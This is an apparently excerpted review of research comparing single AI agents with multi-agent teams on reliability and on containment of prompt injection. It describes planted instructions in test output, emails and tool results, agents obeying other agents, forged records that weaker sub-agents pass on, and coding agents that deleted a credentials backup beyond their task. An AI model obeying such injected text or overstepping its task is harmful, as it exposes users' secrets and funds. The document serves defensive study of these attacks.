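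Other tests with fairly recent models give no clear reason to prefer teams. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a piece of work. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, blames poor coordination rather than poor coding. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes experiments with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A group did significantly better when the more capable GPT-5.4 made the final decision, but the agents were discussing a shared question rather than dividing a job.

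Few firms would let an agent make payments if it failed more than half the time. At the success rates organisations would want before letting an agent work alone, the rule predicts that a team will not make fewer errors than a single agent.

### The 17-fold error figure

The preprint is best known for a different number, its estimate of how much independent agents amplify errors. Kim and Liu (2026) summarised the study on Google's research blog in January 2026, in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. Under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature", they wrote that independent agents amplified errors by 17.2 times and that an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that errors compound up to 17 times faster than with a single agent.

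The preprint defined error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's. By its own averages, single agents failed on 53% of tasks and independent agents on 63%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. A ratio of 17 is impossible when the single agent fails half the time, because the team's failure rate would have to exceed 100%.

In the April 2026 revision, Kim and colleagues keep the 17.2 figure but label it a trace-level measure, meaning that they derived it from the text of the agents' runs. They define amplification for whole tasks separately. The differences in factual errors are much smaller. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents, and the designs in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer.

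The journal article's abstract omits the 17-fold figure but reports an interaction between error amplification and the single agent's score that remains significant under the stricter test (p = 0.030). However, Kim and colleagues gave each design a single amplification value and used it for all six benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether the effect comes from amplification or from some other difference between the designs.

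The reduction in factual errors is a good reason to have an orchestrator review the work. This evidence applies only to agents that make honest mistakes, because no agent in the study was trying to deceive the reviewer.

### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela controlled the amount of computing more tightly than the Google and MIT study did. They counted thinking tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning, before it answers, and gave each design the same limit per question. The limits they tested ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens. When four agents shared a limit of 1,000, each got 250.

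The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required a model to link several facts. A simple example is "Which castle is in the city where the band that made this album was formed?" The agents had no tools, so Tran and Kiela narrowed only the agents' instructions and what the agents read.

They tested five kinds of team. The team most like a single agent has a planner that splits the question into steps, a chain of agents that work through them in order and another agent that writes the answer. In a debate, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before a third decides. The table gives accuracy on the harder question set, MuSiQue, with a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens.

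| Model | One agent | One agent told to analyse the question first | Chain of agents | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 42% | 41% | 33% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 37% | 28% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 45% | 41% | 45% |

The single agent was clearly better with the two open models. With Gemini, debate did slightly better, but the budgets may not have been equal in practice. A single Gemini agent tended to stop thinking long before it reached the limit, while a team called the model several times and produced more thinking in total. Tran and Kiela therefore prompted the single agent to list the question's ambiguities and possible readings before answering. With this prompt, it matched or beat debate on this set.

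Across all models and both question sets, the single agent scored 42% with 1,000 tokens, and the best team scored 39%. With 10,000 tokens, the difference was less than half a percentage point. The teams were well ahead with 100 tokens, but according to Tran and Kiela, neither design can reason usefully with so few.

The two designs also failed in different ways. Tran and Kiela compared the reasoning of a single agent and a chain on 1,175 questions, with both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the chain on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent never considered, but the chain also drifted from the question. In 23 cases the chain had the correct answer in its reasoning but gave another one, a kind of loss that the theory of handoffs predicts.

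A single agent should lose its advantage when it can no longer make good use of its context. To test this, Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3 received. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the chain of agents did better at 70%. Deleting tokens instead left the single agent with a small lead even at the heaviest level. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic left it ahead at every level, and this is a more realistic test because few real documents have 70% of their words replaced at random.

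### Small specialised agents against one large one

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives better evidence for dividing the work. Żywot and colleagues built a team of agents from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). An orchestrator plans the work and sends requests to three sub-agents, one that searches the web, one that runs code and one that reads files. The sub-agents never contact each other. The researchers compared this team with single agents that had all the same tools, one running on Qwen3-8B and one on a version four times as large.

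Of the studies described so far, this one comes closest to testing narrow permissions, since each sub-agent has only its own kind of tool. But the orchestrator can ask for any of the tools, and Żywot and colleagues measured accuracy, not resistance to attack.

| Benchmark | Small single agent | Small team | Large single agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA (research with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
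| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (linking facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

In these runs, the model that made the decisions could think before it acted. The small team tied with the large agent on one benchmark, beat it on one and lost on three, two of them narrowly. That is impressive for a model a quarter of the size, but it does not support the claim in the workshop abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The later text claims only that small teams can outperform them.

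It is also doubtful that specialisation produced the largest gains. On the mathematics problems, the team made no tool calls, so the three specialists did nothing and the orchestrator worked on every problem alone. The team's other new feature was a structured memory, which gives the orchestrator a short record of the work so far instead of the entire history that a single agent receives at every turn. When Żywot and colleagues removed this memory, the mathematics score fell from 55% to 37%, below that of the small single agent. The team hardly used its tools on the science questions either, and removing the memory lowered its score there by 8 points.

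On GAIA and MuSiQue, where the sub-agents did real work, the team beat the small single agent by about one point, which on GAIA is two of 165 questions. When the orchestrator could not think first, the team scored 12.7% on GAIA and the single agent scored 15.2%. These results suggest that the memory helped more than dividing the work did, and a firm could give a single agent the same kind of memory. The team was much faster, however, averaging 8.5 seconds per question with thinking switched on, against 24.8 for the small single agent and 34.3 for the large one.

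The evidence conflicts on whether a team needs a strong orchestrator or strong sub-agents. Żywot and colleagues found that the size of the sub-agents made almost no difference on GAIA as long as thinking was enabled for the orchestrator. The team scored 23.0% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion. Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models from the same company on web research and found that strong sub-agents helped more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, for example, teams solved 42% of the tasks when only the sub-agents were strong, compared with 37% when only the orchestrator was. One possible reason for the conflict is that the Qwen sub-agents Żywot and colleagues used each answered a single request at a time, while those of Kim and colleagues could take several steps before reporting back.

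*Gaia2* (2026) is a newer benchmark in which a main agent can delegate subtasks by sending messages to app-agents. The choice of model mattered in both roles. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the app-agents, the system solved 16.2% of the tasks when the weaker Llama 4 Maverick was the main agent and 29.3% when Claude was. Working as a team helped Llama, but *Gaia2* warns that the overhead of coordination may cancel out the gains for models already trained to handle long tasks on their own. This is close to what the 45% threshold predicts.

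### A million steps without an error

The most striking result in favor of dividing a task among agents comes from the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks.

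Meyerson and colleagues used a new agent for every move. Each agent received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and had no tools. As in Tran and Kiela's experiment, the agents were narrow only in their instructions and the text they were given.

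Small steps alone would not have been enough. If each move is right 99% of the time, the chance of 100 correct moves in a row is 37%, and the chance of a million is practically zero. The system therefore asked for several answers to every step and accepted one once it was k votes ahead of every other answer. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

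1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

To get the chance that a job of s steps contains no error, this number is raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Errors in single answers | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 votes | Lead of 4 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0% | 34% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Each extra vote divides the risk by about 100 in the first row and about 1,000 in the second, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the job's length. Even if one answer in ten were wrong, a lead of eight votes would give a 98% chance of a perfect solution.

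The formula also shows why the steps have to be small. If an agent makes many moves before the vote, all of them must be right for its vote to be correct. With a 1% error rate, giving each agent 1,000 moves would make the job roughly 23,000 times as expensive as giving each agent one, because most of the answers would contain a mistake and few would agree.

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model had become confused. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Discarding them mattered mainly because the errors were not fully independent. On some steps, the first two answers were both wrong far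 more often than chance would explain, and this happened less when the system rejected badly formatted answers instead of repairing them.

The method works only under fairly demanding conditions. Someone has to divide the job into steps in advance and describe what each agent needs to know. The system has to recognize when two answers are the same, which is easy for moves in a puzzle but hard for drafts of a letter. Agents also have to give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. In this experiment, Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves and tested only whether the agents could carry it out. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle, but they chose it because it let them measure errors over a very long job.

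On the invoice desk, voting would suit a step such as copying the amount from an invoice onto the form. The answers should all match, so a random slip in one would be outvoted. Voting would not always protect against a malicious email, because every voter reads the same text. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, an email that fools the model 20% of the time would win only 1.5% of the time. But an email that fools it 70% of the time would win 93% of the time, so voting would make that attack more reliable.

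## Experiments that give each agent its own permissions

Several studies from 2026 test containment by giving agents different permissions and planting malicious text where one of them will read it. Most of the reliability experiments could not test containment because they gave every agent the same tools.

Dividing work among agents is easily confused with dividing authority among them. An organisation divides work when it assigns subtasks to different agents. It divides authority when something outside the model, such as the harness, prevents one agent from doing what another may do. Agents with different subtasks can still have identical permissions, and a harness can also restrict a single agent that does all the work.

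### How CapScope sets and checks permissions

Coding agents often run with all of their user's permissions, so an agent can change a file just by naming it. Security engineers call this ambient authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) proposes CapScope, an addition to the harness that gives each agent its own list of permissions.

In one example, a developer asks agents to fix login code that is failing its tests. An orchestrator delegates the job to a runner, which runs the tests, and a patcher, which edits the code. An attacker has tampered with a test file so that the test output includes an official-looking request to replace a secret key with one the attacker knows. An agent that obeys would let the attacker forge logins.

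Before any agent opens a file, CapScope shows a language model the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. The model predicts which files the job will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a ceiling on what any agent may do during the task. The harness keeps the ceiling where no agent can edit it, so malicious text that an agent reads later cannot raise it. An attacker might still hide an instruction in a file name, an attack that Bouras and colleagues did not test.

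When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it also requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness drops any requested permission that falls outside the ceiling and adds any that the sub-agent's role requires but the orchestrator left out. The runner can then read files and run the tests, while the patcher can change source code. The orchestrator may itself have permission only to read, because what it can grant depends on the ceiling rather than on its own permissions. Delegation can only narrow permissions, so no chain of delegation can produce one that the ceiling lacks.

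From then on, the harness checks every tool call against the calling agent's list of permissions. Each permission allows reading or writing within a given folder, or running commands that begin in a given way. The harness checks each part of a combined command, so an agent with permission to run the tests can't attach a command it isn't allowed to run. Even if the runner in the example tries to carry out the request for a new key, the harness refuses because the runner has no permission to write, so CapScope doesn't need to recognise the text as malicious.

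### Results of the 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They put a malicious instruction in one of five places: the project's README, an instruction file that the system loads automatically for agents, a reusable prompt, a code comment or the test output. The instructions were to take actions that looked ordinary, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Each action left a mark on the disk, so the researchers did not have to rely on the agents' reports. They ran each combination three times under four sets of permissions, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

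| Permissions | Attacks that took effect | Bugs fixed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambient authority for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One standard list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The standard list covered familiar dangers such as deleting whole folders or reading password files, so it missed attacks that used ordinary project actions. The policy for each task was stricter, but it had to allow source code changes because the repair required them. Every agent then had that permission, including the one reading the poisoned test output.

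The model was no harder to fool under CapScope. An agent attempted the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness let it through in three. All three began with the instruction file, which the orchestrator usually reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent may receive broader permissions than its subtask needs, or the malicious text may influence how the orchestrator describes the subtask, so that the sub-agent gets the permission the attacker wants. Rewording an attack would not help against an agent without write permission, but it might help against the orchestrator. The study did not include attackers who adapted their text to the defence.

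CapScope's main drawback was that the average run took more than twice as long as under ambient authority, partly because agents often repeated a request after a refusal. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, but the median was only 208 seconds. Of the seven repairs that counted as failures, two failed because the ceiling left out a permission the patcher needed. In two others, the runner found the right fix but the patcher never received it. In the last three, the tests passed but the run timed out.

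### Dividing work did not contain the attack

Bouras and colleagues used the same team in all four conditions so that only the permissions would vary. The team consisted of an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier that repeated the tests. In the condition shown in the first row of the table, the agents had separate roles and instructions but shared the same permissions, and the attack took effect in 63% of runs. A firm that splits a general agent into specialists and gives them all the same login should therefore expect little containment from it.

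None of the conditions used a single general agent, so the study cannot show whether such an agent is safer or more vulnerable than a team with ambient authority. A team might be more vulnerable because more agents read the poisoned text, or safer because an agent told only to run tests is less likely to edit a file. The study also cannot show how much time dividing the work added or how many repairs failed because of it.

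There is still good reason to think that one agent could not match CapScope's result. Like the general agent on the invoice desk, it would hold a dangerous permission while reading the malicious text, unless the harness withdrew that permission first. In this case, the permission is to change source code.

*AgentCap* (2026) describes a newer system that also narrows permissions as agents delegate. In small controlled scenarios, it granted four permissions where ambient authority would have granted eight, and it rejected all nine attempts to extend delegated permissions or reuse them elsewhere.

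### Studies that include one undivided agent

Other researchers have made the comparison missing from the CapScope study, though each version has a weakness. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, used malicious emails from a public hacking contest against OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Of the 22,899 attacks, 649 succeeded against a single agent running on gpt-5-mini. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 on a pair of agents, a reader that summarised the emails and an actor that saw only the summary and could send messages. Two (0.31%) succeeded. When the reader also had to write its summary in fixed fields, none succeeded, compared with 14% against a single agent that had to use the same fields.

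The comparison favours the pair, because Cheng and Tsao tested it only on attacks that had already beaten the single agent. They also did not measure how well the pair did legitimate work. The task was to summarise emails, which doesn't require sending any, so removing the single agent's sending tool would have stopped all 649 attacks without a second agent. The pair is useful for jobs that require both reading and sending, but the fixed fields would then have to carry enough information for a good reply.

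Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, compared a single unprotected agent with IsolateGPT, a design from other researchers. In IsolateGPT, a planning hub assigns work to separate agents that each control one tool. The comparison used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions planted in what the tools return. Attacks succeeded 39% of the time against the single agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT. But IsolateGPT's weak point, like CapScope's, was the part that decides what the others do. In another test, malicious text from a document database reached the hub, and attacks then succeeded in 43% to 55% of cases.

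On tasks that required two tools, IsolateGPT's isolation reduced the share of correct tool calls from 79% to 37%, caused the system to misclassify 18% of legitimate tasks as attacks, and raised the average time from 10 seconds to 34.

Ji and colleagues prefer their own system, SEAgent, which doesn't require dividing the work. It records where information came from and applies rules to the route that information takes. One rule blocks sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside text. SEAgent stopped every attack in their benchmark tests and was roughly as accurate as an unprotected agent on ordinary tasks, though those tasks came from a different benchmark. On the invoice desk, the same rule would block every payment that begins with an emailed invoice, so the firm would need an exception for these payments, the action it most wants to protect.

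Giving agents separate tools also fails to contain an attack if the agents obey one another. In a demonstration by Ji and colleagues, a web-search agent had no tool for unlocking a door, but it asked a smart-lock agent to unlock one, which complied.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a larger scale, distributing AgentDojo's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. Without any attack, the teams completed 71.7% of tasks on average across five models, compared with 71.0% for single agents, so dividing the tools had little effect on task completion. But attacks on the teams still succeeded 36% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the orchestrator could ask any sub-agent to act. The rates were 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that these fixed attacks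 may be too weak for newer models.

They then added CaMeL, a defence that splits each agent into a model that plans without seeing outside text and one that reads it but has no tools. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had copied outside text into its request to another, and the second agent treated it as a trusted instruction. Passing outside text through a separate channel that the next agent's planning model couldn't see stopped those attacks too.

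### An acting agent that receives only short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent reads without changing its permissions. The acting agent has privileged tools but cannot read untrusted text. It is paired with an exploring agent, which can read that text but has no privileged tools. The exploring agent can follow the acting agent's progress, so it sends only what the acting agent needs for its next step, in a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark. Another model checks each hint for signs of an attack.

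The design relies on the observation that even the strongest models can be misled, but usually only by long texts. Hu and colleagues tested it against single agents on AgentDojo and on DecodingTrust-Agent, which covers finance and customer-management tasks. They also tested it on software repairs from SWE-bench, with malicious instructions added to the bug reports.

| Test and model | Tasks solved, one agent | Tasks solved, Twin Agent | Successful attacks, one agent | Successful attacks, Twin Agent |
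| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

This is the best evidence so far that a narrow handoff can preserve both usefulness and security. The pair fixed none of the software bugs when the exploring agent could send nothing, so most of the gain came from allowing even 100 characters. Some losses are not visible in the averages, such as the drop from 90% to 67% in the share of AgentDojo's messaging tasks solved.

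Hu and colleagues also attacked the software-repair version with hints written to defeat it. In a separate test, the exploring agent copied the malicious hint every time. In the full system, at least one such hint got past the detector in 57 of 232 tasks, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks. None of these 11 attacks worked again when the researchers repeated each one five times, so chance clearly played a part. But an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 15 attempts would give the attacker roughly even odds of succeeding at least once.

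Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as one agent, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that it is secure. In the software tests, the acting agent could also read the project's files directly. Hiding the bug report from it would not protect it from the malicious comments and test output in the CapScope experiment.

### Separation of duties

Accountants have long required that nobody both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate made of ordinary software approves or rejects it, an executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works only once and only for the exact contents the gate checked, so an agent cannot get a harmless file approved and then change it.

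Jing's benchmark used 313 prepared cases rather than attacks on a model. The cases included 117 dangerous, executable commands whose wording disguised what they did. The table shows how many of these commands got through as Jing added protections.

| Protection | Disguised commands that got through |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98.3% |
| Rules applied to the text of the command | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
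| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

A sandbox confines a program to certain files and functions regardless of which commands it receives. Most of the improvement in the last row therefore comes from a protection that a firm could also apply to one general agent. Jing says so, and reports the figures separately to avoid attributing the sandbox's effect to the four roles.

The full system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%), while the gate refused none. The sandbox allowed writing in fewer places than the gate did, so it blocked actions the gate had already approved. Better coordination between the two might let some of these tasks through.

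The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the commands against the real sandbox, five (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five that the simulation had predicted, so the match between the totals is partly luck. A comparison of 88 commands run with and without the sandbox gives firmer evidence that it works. Switching it off allowed 45 commands that it had blocked, and no command succeeded only with the sandbox on.

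Jing also tested whether instructions alone could replace the gate. Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to require approval before anything dangerous. They let through 90% to 100% of the disguised commands. This count is harsh because it treats a request for human approval as permission, on the assumption that an unattended agent would approve its own request.

### Which part of the authorisation does the work

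In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested separate parts of an authorisation system. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher that gathers information, then a validator that judges whether the task is safe, and finally an executor that can change a database of emails. Of the 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe task. The researchers then required each task to have its own digitally signed approval and to comply with a separate policy on which actions may affect which data before the executor could run it. With both checks in place, the executor carried out no unsafe tasks, even though the attacker still fully controlled the validator.

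Safin and colleagues then removed the checks one at a time, assuming that the attacker had stolen the signing key. The policy alone stopped every attack, while signatures alone stopped none, because a signature shows who approved an action but not whether the action is allowed. Signatures could still help against an attacker without the key, which this experiment did not test.

The complete success in the main tests is unsurprising, because the policy copied the labels the researchers used to mark tasks as unsafe. They also wrote a second policy without using those labels, and it gave the same result. However, it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, which a policy for a real business would be unlikely to do.

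A different attack made the system less useful. The researcher agent retrieved a document that falsely claimed someone had already approved the task. The validator approved no unsafe tasks, but the false claims led it to reject 49% of the legitimate ones. Adding an agent that removed such claims reduced this to 7%. The false claims were conspicuous, and subtler ones would probably be harder to remove.

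The policy in this study checks only the proposed action and the data that action would affect, so it would work equally well with one general agent. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for checks outside the model but only weak evidence for using four agents.

### Damage within an agent's permissions

Permissions cannot prevent every harmful use of an action that an agent needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) describes an example from AgentDojo in which an agent has to read a landlord's notice and change the user's standing order for the rent. The notice also contains a malicious instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a harness that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or neither.

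Sharma and colleagues also explain that a low attack success rate can be misleading, because an attack fails when the model ignores the malicious text, even if the harness would have allowed it. They therefore present each defence with actions that the task does not require, whether or not an agent ever attempted them, and measure how many it permits. This number could not be predicted from the defence's attack success rate or from how many tasks agents completed under it. CapScope's results are somewhat less open to this problem, because its agents attempted the attack in nearly half the runs, according to its logs.

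A narrow agent can also do harm without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that contained two junk files and a backup of login credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup. An agent that only cleans up folders needs permission to delete files in them, so limiting its permissions to that job would not have protected the backup.

Data can also leak through permitted actions. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope does not protect secrets, because an agent allowed to read one file and write another can copy information between them. Some search commands can also look outside the folders on an agent's list, and running a project's tests means running whatever code the project contains. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes forbidding dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending a message. This would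 not prevent the misuse of a single permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong account.

### Predicting the permissions a task needs

All of these limits depend on someone choosing the right permissions, and models are not reliable at this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task required and granted sensitive ones that it did not. Making the models more cautious would correct only the second mistake and probably worsen the first. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises another benchmark of ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models granted substantial excess privilege, and they made more errors when requests were incomplete or tasks poorly defined.

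*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft's service and 3% on Google's, several different sets of permissions would each be enough, but would no longer be if any permission were removed. These sets allow different operations, so least privilege alone does not determine which one an agent should receive.

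*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that companies assign permissions by job title only because nobody could set them separately for each task an employee does. An agent's task is given as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns the task. CapScope does this successfully for small repairs, where the request and the file names show most of what the agents will need. Bouras and colleagues expect it to miss more permissions in large reorganisations of code, where agents discover much of the work along the way.

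The invoice desk is an easier case, because its three agents do the same job every day and a person can write and test their permissions once.

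## Experiments on what goes wrong in the messages between agents

On the invoice desk, agents can pass along a false account number without any of them exceeding its permissions. A single general agent has no handoffs, so any harm that handoffs cause is a disadvantage of dividing the work.

When passing work to another agent, an agent may leave out where a claim came from. It may also follow another agent's unauthorised instructions. The agent that reads outside material may be worse at spotting a forgery than the agent it reports to. If agents share a memory or a folder, one false entry can mislead agents that never exchanged a message with its author. An agent may also send confidential data to another agent that isn't allowed to see it.

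### A weak reader working for a strong orchestrator

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what happens when a strong orchestrator leaves the reading to a cheaper sub-agent. They used two coding agents that can start sub-agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and didn't change either product's code.

The agents answered 180 two-choice questions about invented facts by searching a folder of files. The folder always held the genuine record, but the researchers added forged records that supported the wrong answer. Except in one control condition, each forgery had two clues that it was fake. It was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record had. A wrong answer counted as an error only if the agent had answered the same question correctly without the forgery.

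In Claude Code, the orchestrator ran on Claude Opus 5 and the sub-agent on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. When the orchestrator had to delegate, the harness disabled its file tools, so it had only the sub-agent's report to work from. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra, and the researchers could only instruct the orchestrator to delegate and then check that it had. The table shows errors out of 180.

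| Product and type of forgery | Orchestrator reads | Weaker model works alone | Weaker sub-agent reads for orchestrator | Equally strong sub-agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, several forgeries combined | 99 | not tested | 122 | not tested |
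| Codex, one false claim repeated | 0 | not tested | 0 | not tested |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | not tested | 128 | not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | not tested | 180 | not tested |

Delegating to a weaker model did the most damage when the orchestrator would have caught the forgery itself, and added little when the orchestrator would have been fooled anyway. Wang and Mannby report only two errors in 1,080 trials in which a strong orchestrator did the reading itself, but that total leaves out the rows in which Codex made 99 and 172 errors. Because they designed the forgeries so that only a careful reader would notice them, the error rates don't show how often an ordinary forgery would succeed.

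The paper's title also slightly overstates the result. In the three rows that include the weaker model alone, the team made fewer errors than that model, though far more than the orchestrator. The team also did not simply repeat the weaker model's mistakes. With the combined forgeries, it got 18 facts wrong that Haiku alone had got right, and 79 right that Haiku alone had got wrong. Some of these differences are due to chance, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

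### Controls and null results

Wang and Mannby tested whether delegation alone caused the errors, since any summary loses some information. They repeated the delegation with no forgery in the folder, and neither product made an error on any of the 180 facts. They also replaced the weaker sub-agent with one as strong as the orchestrator, which almost eliminated the errors. Together, these results are good evidence that the sub-agent's weakness contributed to the errors.

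The wording of the task could also have contributed. An orchestrator that reads the files itself must choose between two named answers, whereas a sub-agent is usually asked to summarise the files. The researchers could give both the same wording only in a simple harness they wrote themselves, so wording may still explain part of the result in the two products.

Wang and Mannby used the same harness to test other pairs of models. Claude Opus 4.6 erred on 4 of 180 facts with a copy of itself as the reader, 98 with GPT-4o mini, 118 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. They conclude that errors rise steadily as the reader gets weaker. But gpt-oss-20b is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and does better on most general tests, so general ability may be a poor guide to how well a model spots forgeries.

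A forged file that openly gave instructions to automated readers never worked, and repeating a false claim in several files had no effect on Codex. When the researchers removed both clues from the correction notice, delegation made no difference, because the orchestrators believed the notice almost every time even without delegating.

The effect also did not appear in a code repository, where Wang and Mannby point out that an agent can check a claim with a single search. It did appear in small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and an archive of policies. The orchestrator made no errors in these tests when it read the material itself, but delegation led to errors on 8, 10 and 14 of 20 facts. An invoice desk is probably more like the archive than the code, unless the agents can look up each bank account in a reliable register.

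### What the summaries left out

Claude Code makes the sub-agent's reports visible, so the researchers could see what reached the orchestrator. When Opus 5 opened the combined forgeries itself, it mentioned their missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 runs. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer 64% of the time when a report didn't mention the missing provenance, compared with 22% when it did.

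A warning in the summary therefore seems to help, but far less than reading the file. This is only a correlation, because nobody controlled what Haiku included. With the expert's note, the reports failed to mention the missing provenance even more often, in 125 of 180 runs, but the error rate was not clearly different between reports without the warning (13%) and those with it (7%).

Another possible cause is that orchestrators check less when they delegate. In Claude Code, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the combined forgeries itself and 3.2 when it delegated. Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that delegates no longer has an occasion to check a claim against the original record. They have not tested this by keeping the sub-agent and forcing the orchestrator to make one such check.

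### Cheap models as narrow agents

When a firm splits invoice processing among several agents, the agent that reads the emails is the one exposed to forgeries, and the agents after it may never see the evidence that would reveal them. The firm may still want to use its cheapest model for reading, because there are many emails and the task looks easy. According to Wang and Mannby, a cheaper sub-agent often costs a tenth as much per token.

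The usual tests would not reveal how easily a small model is fooled by false records. In experiments by Żywot and colleagues, much smaller sub-agents did almost as well as large ones on research questions, but the tests contained no planted false records. A firm should therefore test a cheap model on both forged and genuine invoices, and compare its errors with those of the stronger model. Cheap models seem safer for later steps, where the input is a form that software has already checked.

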